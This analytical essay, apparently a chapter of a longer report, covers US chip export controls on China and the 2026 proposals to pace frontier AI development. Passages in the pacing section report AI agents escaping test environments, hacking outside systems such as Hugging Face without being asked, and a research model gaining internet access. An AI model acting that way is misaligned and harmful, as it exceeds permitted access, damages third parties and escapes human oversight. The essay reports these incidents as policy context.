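The race argument also persuades individuals in China. On 13 September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that went viral. Zhang (2026) translates part of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run fast on particular chips, and expects AI to match him at this within a year. He considered slacking off or sabotaging the training of DeepSeek's models, but he wrote that other companies' models would develop anyway and end his career just the same, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

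This is the replacement excuse, and for Liu it is close to valid. One engineer working slowly will hardly delay AI, and he didn't claim otherwise. His rivals are other companies, not the United States, and he personally stands to lose his craft. A government that controls a large share of the world's computing power can't say its own choices have so little effect, although Truman used almost the same words about the hydrogen bomb.

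Liu also assumed that AI would do more harm in a rival's hands. He wanted everyone to have cheap access to the best AI and didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. Chinese readers mostly supported Liu. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to take it down, so the post represents his own view, not company policy.

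Zhang argues that each side now misreads the other's motives. She told a Chinese acquaintance in the industry that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he believes in democracy, and the acquaintance found this almost too simple to be true. Political analysts in Beijing tend to look for a coordinated plan against China behind such statements. Chinese engineers used to think they shared a project with the Americans, but they have started to agree with the analysts. Someone who thinks Amodei's warnings about AI are a trick to hold China back will also think an American offer to slow down is a trick.

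## Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Supporters say that selling chips to China gives away America's lead. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and its allies have replied that the Chinese company Huawei will supply China anyway, so refusing to sell gives Huawei the market. Each side describes the other's policy as a loss, so their disagreement must come from something other than the loss frame.

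### The decisions since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department said China could use the chips for weapons and surveillance. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that the United States used to aim for a lead of a couple of generations in such technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

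Officials also use public remarks to persuade, but Sullivan made his before the decision and stated the baseline he was measuring from. Selling China a chip two generations behind did not count as a loss for America under the old aim, but selling almost any useful chip did under the new one.

Nvidia designed slower chips to fit the export rules. When the government tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 too, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors that the licence requirement could cost it $5.5 billion.

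The administration reversed itself in July. David Sacks argued that selling a weaker American chip would deprive Huawei of sales it could use to grow and compete abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the sales to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, so bargaining may explain the reversal just as well as either argument. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

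The next dispute was over the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, the Blackwell. On 2 December 2025 Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, urged a Senate subcommittee to keep the H200 from China. Chhabra (2025) predicted in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that people would come to see looser controls as "strategic folly" comparable to letting China join the World Trade Organization.

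Six days later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. He described this mostly as a gain for American jobs and taxpayers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

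Chinese companies could also rent chips that they couldn't buy, because existing controls covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers this kind of access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. An H200 has nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. That is less than 4 percent of what DeepSeek's founder said his company had, if he was counting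 full-strength chips. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might pass them on to China. Many American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule formally ended most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

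The stated purpose of the new rule is to stop remote computing from being used to get around existing restrictions. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen such an arrangement before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly thinks losing AI to China would be the end of everything, while Lutnick's Commerce Department had been licensing H200s. The unusual authorship suggests that officials with different ideas of what America stood to lose were making different parts of the policy.

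Congress may now tighten the controls further. By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to put three measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

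- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips that they ship abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules.

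On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding such measures to the defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple passing at up to 65 percent.

A scandal strongly influenced the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that lawmakers suspect of diverting chips to China. Some lawmakers also suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang testified that he had not believed either suspicion at the time and had never given her confidential information. The scandal could change votes without changing anyone's view of whether America gains or loses by selling chips.

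### Lead in computing power or share of the market

Supporters of controls warn that America could lose its lead in computing power. "Our present task is largely to avoid squandering our advantage," Anthropic wrote in a paper that describes two scenarios for 2028. It wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI capabilities, and warns that they will lose it if America gives its technology "directly to our competitors". In one scenario, American models have that lead, while in the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind because America kept selling chips and left loopholes open.

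Nvidia has measured loss by its market share. In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent since the start of Biden's term. He called the controls a failure that had spurred Chinese competitors. Sacks applies the same measure to the whole country, defining winning as a world that runs on American technology.

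| | For tighter controls | For selling more |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | America's lead in computing power | American companies' share of the world market |
| What the other policy loses | Months of lead in frontier AI | China's market, and perhaps others later |
| What China will do anyway | Replace American chips as soon as it can | Buy from Huawei whatever Nvidia cannot sell |
| What would refute the claim | Chinese labs matching the best American models using only Chinese chips | Chinese labs remaining short of chips although Huawei sells all it can make |
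| Commercial interest | Anthropic competes with Chinese labs for customers and chips | Nvidia earns revenue from sales to China |

The two sides rely on different versions of the inevitability premise. Nvidia makes a replacement excuse, arguing that refusing to sell achieves little because China will get its chips from somebody. Anthropic replies that China will seek independence from American chips however many it can buy, and points out that Beijing started its big chip investment programmes years before the controls.

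Both predictions could be right. China may be determined to replace Nvidia and still be unable to do so for years. In that case, selling chips would help Chinese AI in the meantime without slowing Huawei down.

### How much Huawei can supply

The two feared losses, China gaining computing power from Nvidia's chips and Huawei gaining sales from a ban, can't both be large. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power a year, Huawei can make 30, and Nvidia would supply the rest. A ban leaves China 70 units short, and Huawei gains at most 30 units of sales. If Huawei could make 90, it might gain as many as 90, but China would be only 10 short. Nvidia's warning about Huawei is therefore strongest when Huawei can meet most of the demand, which is also when a ban denies China the least computing power.

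For now, Huawei seems closer to the first situation. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' plans that forecast Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow, since that percentage would halve even if its production rose by half while Nvidia's tripled, but the company would be far from replacing Nvidia.

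The size of the gap is uncertain. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies produced about 100 times as many. By those figures, Chinese output, adjusted for capability, would be 0.25 percent of American output. Five months later, his own company's paper gave Huawei a share 16 times as large. His figures came partly from officials' testimony in mid-2025 and may cover only the most advanced chips.

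Anthropic's paper also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. This is probably the most useful of the three ratios because it compares the computing power each country can use, whoever made the chips.

Huawei's best chips also use energy less efficiently than Nvidia's, but China can compensate by generating more electricity. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, according to Chhabra. China's shortage of advanced chips is harder to overcome because it can't buy the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and can't yet mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Extra orders from Chinese customers would not by themselves remove either obstacle, so the MATCH Act might matter more in the long run than another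 limit on Nvidia.

The behavior of Chinese companies also suggests that Huawei's chips are not yet a full substitute. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Buyers would have little reason to take that risk if they could get enough comparable chips from Huawei.

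Executives at leading Chinese labs have worried that a shortage of computing power will leave China further behind, according to Anthropic. Suppose a lab that lost its American chips needed a year between major releases instead of six months. If each release still brought the same improvement, the lab would progress at half its previous speed, adding six months to the American lead every year. The loss would be smaller if the lab used the extra time to make each release a bigger improvement.

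DeepSeek provides some evidence for the other side. It has adapted models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, so it can use those chips to answer users' questions. That work is less demanding than training a frontier model, and Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek used banned American chips to train its latest model as of May. But each Huawei chip used to answer questions frees an American one for training. Controls probably do encourage Chinese developers to learn Huawei's system, as Nvidia warned.

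That cost could grow if Huawei later makes enough chips to export. Selling American chips to China may not prevent this, given Beijing's response to the H20. In December 2025 Sacks himself said on Bloomberg Television that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted its own chip industry. Chinese developers can't come to depend on chips that their government tells them not to buy. Beijing hasn't rejected all Nvidia chips, though. According to Faisal, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest reported quarter.

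The current figures support the claim by supporters of controls that Huawei can't supply China with chips in the amounts and quality that the country's leading labs want. But they don't show that controls guarantee a large lead. DeepSeek's founder already puts the gap at 12 to 18 months, which is within the range Anthropic hopes to lock in by 2028, while Anthropic says only that American models are "at least several months" ahead. If the founder is right, the existing controls have achieved more than Anthropic acknowledges in its paper, despite the loopholes.

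Anthropic's case is also hard to refute with the evidence people usually argue about. Its supporters can credit the controls if Chinese labs fall behind, and blame smuggling, remote access and copying if the labs keep up. Chhabra told the Senate that the question was where America would be without the controls, which nobody can observe. The new rule may make the case easier to test, because it closes one of the main loopholes. If it is well enforced and the best Chinese labs don't slow down within a year or two, supporters will no longer be able to blame that loophole.

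### Who gains from each argument

Anthropic would profit from tighter controls because it competes with Chinese labs that often sell cheaper models, and it needs chips that are in short supply. Chhabra had also coordinated technology policy in Biden's White House, so he was partly defending his own work, although he told the Senate that the Biden administration had acted too slowly. But Anthropic has accepted some cost for its position by refusing, since September 2025, to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

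Nvidia's interest is more direct, but it is smaller than the size of the Chinese market suggests. Chip manufacturers have struggled to keep up with demand, so Nvidia can sell other customers many of the chips that China would have bought. Nvidia is probably more worried that Huawei could take over the Chinese market and eventually compete with it elsewhere.

Sacks came to the White House from a venture capital firm and kept some technology investments under ethics waivers. The government itself had a financial interest once it claimed a share of the sales.

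Nvidia changed its argument when the politics changed. Huang's written testimony of 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), never mentions Huawei. He still wanted the world's AI infrastructure to use American technology, but he added that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied against the Gain AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to China. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

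Huang's new principle sounds like Sullivan's but is much weaker. If America has 11 times as much computing power as China, Nvidia could sell China enough chips to cut the ratio to two to one and still satisfy Huang's principle. Anthropic would consider that a disaster. People who agree that America must keep its lead can therefore still disagree about nearly every sale.

### What the frame explains

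Prospect theory fits both sides, which makes it hard to use as an explanation of the policy. For those focused on keeping a lead in computing power, selling chips is a sure loss, and refusing is a gamble that Huawei won't catch up. For those focused on market share, refusing is the sure loss, and selling is a gamble that China won't use the chips to overtake America. Suppose each side compares a sure loss of 3 units with a 30 percent chance of losing 10. In Tversky and Kahneman's formulas, the sure loss feels about 35 percent as bad as losing 10, and the gamble about 33 percent as bad. Risk seeking in losses would therefore tip supporters of controls towards refusing and Nvidia's allies towards selling.

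So fear of loss alone doesn't determine whether officials sell the chips, and knowing which loss they feared isn't enough to explain their decision. When American policy moved from Sullivan's reference point to Sacks's in 2025, the president, his advisers and the trade negotiations with China had changed too. Any of these could have changed the decision without a change in framing.

IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) describes a survey that the Ronald Reagan Institute published on 3 December. When asked to choose, 64 percent of Americans said chip policy should prioritize stopping China from gaining a military advantage in AI, while 24 percent preferred letting American companies sell their technology abroad. When asked only whether the government should strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, 57 percent said yes and 36 percent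 said no.

The margin in favor of restriction shrank from 40 points to 21 when the question no longer mentioned a military advantage. That could be a framing effect, but the questions also differ in substance, since someone can put security first and still think strict limits go too far. A better test would ask everyone about the same limit, but tell half of them that selling would shrink America's lead and the other half that refusing would give the market to Huawei.

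Almost everyone at the Senate hearing used the loss frame. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott, who wanted to block chip sales, saying "Losing this race is not an option." Huang told the same committee that America "must win the global AI competition". A senator who accepted both statements would still need to know how many chips Huawei could make to decide whether to restrict sales.

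The evidence for controls also weakens the wider race argument. If Chinese labs would fall far behind without American chips, then the strong version of the inevitability premise, that China will build AGI just as soon whatever America does, is false. In the expected-value model above, abstaining becomes the better choice once the rival is unlikely enough to build AGI on its own. Controls effective enough to lower that likelihood would make restraint safer, which is why they matter to plans for slowing AI down.

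Chip export controls might only postpone a Chinese AGI, and they could make China less likely to trust an American offer of restraint. In its paper, Anthropic expects a large lead over China to reduce the pressure to release models before they are safe, but it also wants democracies to adopt AI faster.

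## Proposals in 2026 to slow AI down

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI said that frontier AI was developing too fast. They asked for pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible, without stopping. President Trump and the Speaker of the House replied that slowing down would give China the lead.

### How the builders came to ask

In July, before their bosses made similar requests, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. According to the think tank IFP, they claimed that the companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down would be good. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into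 outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote in a post that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Coxon's post may have affected the timing, but the idea was already under discussion. Sam Altman replied that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

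In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents had worked together on hacking that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

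He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

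Altman agreed with the aim and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also publicly backed Amodei. None of them had to slow down yet, because the only firm commitment was the first step, which limits secrecy but doesn't restrict how fast they develop AI.

### Amodei's conditions about China

Amodei accepted much of the race argument. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger". He wrote that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and, if they kept control, could dominate democracies militarily. He concluded that democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead.

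This condition is hard to reconcile with the year or two Amodei wanted. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. If DeepSeek's founder is right that the lead is 12 to 18 months, America could slow down by a year but not by two. Amodei would therefore need either a longer lead or for China to slow down too. The need for a longer lead may be why he asked for tighter export controls in the same essay.

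America's lead also limits how much safety it could gain by slowing down alone. If a swarm that could take over the internet is dangerous no matter who controls it, and a Chinese lab would build one nine months after American labs could have, American restraint would delay the danger by at most nine months. The delay could be longer if Chinese labs depend on American progress, and it would be more useful if they adopted the safety methods that Americans developed during it.

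Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains what China would lead in, by how much, or how a better model would become military power. These are fair questions, since a Chinese company could release the best model in October and lose the lead in November without anyone's security changing. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey China. But Amodei allows that China could lose control of its AI, and describes military domination as what could happen if China kept control. A better criticism is that a very large American lead might frighten Beijing into acting before the lead became permanent, as Katzke and Futerman warned.

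### The replies from Washington and Beijing

Trump answered the next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland, that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he also blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". This second reason for not slowing down would have been enough without China, because there is nothing to gain by slowing down if the dangers aren't real.

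House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, and that the companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Bessent's position was milder than Johnson's and compatible with Amodei's. He wanted AI labs to be accountable for what they made, but said it was important to stay ahead of China.

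In *The AI danger that matters most?*, the columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) gives a fuller argument. He says that America could always have built more missiles if it fell behind during the Cold War, but that AI is different because better AI builds better AI. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, who says AI can improve so fast that once a country falls behind, "it's impossible for you to ever catch up". Brose's company sells AI-driven weapons, but his point deserves an answer because, if he is right, a country that lost the lead could not regain it.

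Amodei's first reason for slowing down is the same fact, that AI now helps to build AI. If this makes a lead permanent, it also makes mistakes harder to correct, because people would have less time to notice that a model was misaligned before it helped to build the next one. Brose's argument also implies that China should already be unable to catch up, since America has been ahead throughout. A defender could plausibly reply that AI has only recently become good enough at research for the argument to apply, but then we can't use the history of the contest to judge whether a lost lead would be permanent.

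Beijing objected to the plan for nearly the opposite reason. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei asked for restrictions to slow China down while saying he would eventually need its cooperation. The foreign ministry dismissed talk of a slowdown as fear-mongering.

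This is partly a misreading, since Amodei was mainly asking American companies to slow down. But Xiang saw a real inconsistency. Amodei wanted to keep America's lead and use part of it for safety, and his plan gave China no prospect of catching up. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a report in the state-owned Global Times, quotes a telecoms analyst, Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would slow down and said that each wanted the others to. Shultz (2026), an American critic, made a similar complaint in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. He accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War, and noted that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

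Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected that Amodei would give away the US lead in AI, while Chinese officials objected that he was trying to make it permanent.

### What slowing down would cost

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) takes the safety case for slowing AI development as given and examines how a slowdown would affect US national security. Parrack argues that America's main advantage is its computing power, and that a lead of a few months in research matters less.

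The calculation starts from an estimate that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Several large companies divide the American share, so a leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra computing power lets a lab run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers, but some work has to wait for earlier results. Parrack therefore estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, if both labs have equally capable AI. This is close to a square-root rule, in which four times the computing power doubles the speed.

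On these numbers, an American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with 29 percent of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much computing power for research as the Chinese lab, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and have 43 percent of its total left over.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and move most of it away from research that makes AI more capable. In its example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for such research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year.

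The table combines their example with Parrack's figures and the square-root rule. It gives speed and the lead in terms of the leading Chinese lab's current rate of progress, and assumes that both labs initially use the same share of their computing power for research.

| Scenario | American lab's speed | Chinese lab's speed | American lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pacing | 1.9 | 1 | 10 to 11 months longer |
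| The American lab cuts research from 64 to 15 percent of its computing power | 0.9 | 1 | About 1 month shorter |
| The same cut, but America has only seven times China's computing power | 0.8 | 1 | 2 to 3 months shorter |
| The same cut, and China pools its computing power to match one American lab | 0.9 | 1.9 | About 12 months shorter |

A six-month lead would last about five years in the second row and only six months in the last. Parrack lists as an objection that China could pool its computing power, and the objection is serious. If China's leading lab has 29 percent of the country's AI computing power, a single project with all of the country's AI computing power would match the best-equipped American lab. If the lab's share is smaller, the project would have more computing power than any one American lab. There was no sign in 2026 that China was centralising its computing power, but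 an American slowdown might give it a reason to try. If America noticed in time, it could lift its cap or pool its own computing power.

The first row also gives some reason to doubt the model. If American labs pulled ahead by ten months a year, their lead would be enormous by now, but the Global Times cites a 2026 Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese AI models at 2.7 percent. Perhaps computing power made less difference to research speed before AI could do much of the research, as Parrack suggests. Or perhaps Chinese labs catch up by copying, in which case the effect of pacing depends on how much they can still copy.

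Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might not lose any time, since OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Some accidents do cause delays like these, but a company could avoid them with better containment and otherwise run at full speed, so they don't show that a cap on research would cause no delay.

Another problem with the plan to use computing power as a reserve is that speeding up becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. If America let China come close before speeding up again, it would be doing so with more capable AI than today's. The reserve is useful only if the time gained has made fast progress much safer, or if the government is willing to take the risk anyway.

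Even if the two countries had equally good models, computing power would still be valuable, because America could run about nine times as many copies. If China used half its computing power for research and American companies together used the same amount, America would have 17 times as much left over (8.5 units to China's 0.5). The copies could work in offices and factories or defend computer networks. But having more copies doesn't guarantee that America would put them to use. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander thinks applications are where China is most likely to dominate, since it already outdoes America in most advanced manufacturing.

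Alexander agrees with Parrack that the quality of the models depends mainly on the computing power used to train them, and that most clever methods soon spread to the other country or are stolen. Ordinary safety rules would therefore slow American progress very little. If a rule used up 5 percent of American computing power, a ninefold advantage would fall to about 8.6-fold, and the square-root rule implies that research would slow by only 2.5 percent. Johnson's warning was about a moratorium, not a rule of that size.

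How long the advantage lasts depends on export controls. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its restrictions as poorly as it has so far, and in the late 2030s if America enforces and extends them. A slowdown of a year or two starting in 2027 would end before either date. *Why America Wins* expects China to be in a strong position if self-improving AI doesn't arrive until the 2030s.

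Even people who agree on the size of the lead can disagree about whether to slow down, because they value the lead differently. In the expected-value model above, building was worth 0.68 with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and a 70 percent chance of coming first. Suppose pacing lowers the chance of coming first to 60 percent. Pacing then breaks even if it also lowers the risk of catastrophe to 15 percent. It would have to lower the risk to about 11 percent if a Chinese victory were worth only 0.2, but only to 19 percent if a Chinese victory were worth 0.9. Amodei and Bessent both fear a Chinese lead, so Amodei must expect pacing to make AI much safer or to shrink the lead very little.

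### Theft, verification and a deal

Copying makes America's lead less secure whether or not it slows down. Parrack cites a RAND report which found that frontier labs were not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state. If spies steal an American model, China can gain months of progress at once. Parrack thinks a lead is worth little if someone can steal it, and sees this as a reason to slow down and improve security first.

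Opponents of a slowdown could argue instead that, if security is poor, slowing down may be worse for America than racing, at least if winning is all that matters. After a theft, a lab that is still racing can start to pull ahead again, but one that has agreed to a cap may be stuck level with its rival.

But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American pacing would slow China too, because its companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to copy. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if America slowed down. They separate what China develops itself from what it gets from America through smuggled chips, spying and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). They think distillation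 matters most, because it may contribute a lot and would be relatively easy to reduce.

The argument could depend on the size of this effect. Suppose America has a nine-month lead and runs at half speed for a year. If China kept its present speed, the lead would fall to three months. If half of China's progress came from America, and that half also slowed by half, the lead would fall only to six months. China probably wouldn't slow down right away, since its labs could first finish copying what American labs had already built.

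Verification is the largest obstacle to an agreement. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the science of verification nascent and says nobody yet knows what is technically possible (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Large data centres may be visible from outside, as Katzke and Futerman expect, but pacing is harder to check than a complete stop. Companies would keep using the same data centres to serve customers, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing. Evaluators inside American companies could find out, but nobody has explained how Americans would get similar access to DeepSeek, or Chinese inspectors to OpenAI.

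China also needs a reason to agree. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China to get a deal in which both sides slow down.

This is more realistic about China than Amodei's plan, which offers China safety but no relief from export controls. But a threat can work only if China believes America would drop it in return for cooperation. If America did ease its restrictions, it would give up some of the advantage in computing power that makes pacing look tolerable in Parrack's calculation. It would also have less protection if China broke the deal.

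### What companies and the government did

OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Four days before the pause, the Global Times had published Ma's prediction that no company would slow down. OpenAI resumed with no live internet access for frontier training and a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

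Eleven days is about 4 to 6 percent of a lead of six to nine months, so the pause left most of that lead intact even if Chinese labs lost no time. Still, OpenAI stopped without waiting for Google or China to do the same, which suggests that a company will accept a short delay when it can't trust its own containment. The pause doesn't show whether a company would accept a year's delay to reduce a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

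On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. None of these deadlines limits how fast the companies may develop AI.

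The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit that month. A hotline is a much smaller step than a joint slowdown, but Beijing agreed to it within weeks of rejecting Amodei's essay. This fits Singer's view that China's first reaction reflected its rivalry with America and may change if its own models start to misbehave.

In November, Amodei (2026) followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a federal law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, with whom Anthropic had already begun working. The law would also pace the frontier and set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still thought that pausing AI altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not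 allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's reply to those who worry about China, which is that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backed the three chip-control measures before Congress, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. Mowshowitz agrees about China but doubts that Anthropic's precautions are nearly enough.

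### Whether the race argument prevented a slowdown

By early December there was no binding limit on the speed of American AI development. Trump and Johnson both gave the race argument as a reason, but they had other reasons too. Trump didn't believe the warnings. Garekar (2026) adds in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was divided and that Trump's allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, points out that the industry had not agreed on what counted as pacing, that some frontier developers didn't support it, and that antitrust law might stand in the way.

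A binding slowdown would probably have failed in the autumn of 2026 even without a Chinese AI industry. Trump had removed Biden's reporting rules on his first day in office, and he kept supporting data centres while politicians in both parties were withdrawing their support. Competition with China gave him a popular reason for a policy he already preferred. It may have mattered more in Congress, where some members feared both AI and China, but Congress never voted on a slowdown, so there is no voting record to confirm this.

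The argument had a clearer effect on the terms of the proposals. Amodei limited the slowdown to the size of the American lead, ruled out a pause and combined his plan with tighter export controls. He probably meant this, since he had held similar views for years, though he may have written parts of it to win over Washington. These terms also gave Beijing its main reason for rejecting the plan, which may have made his third step harder to achieve.

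The Accord also fits this pattern. Sixteen days after saying that he wanted to keep America ahead, Trump signed commitments to outside audits, which Amodei had also sought in his first step. America's position relative to China can hardly have changed in that time. Fear of losing did not stop the government from adopting safety measures that slowed companies only a little, but no one had yet asked it to accept a measure that would slow them substantially.
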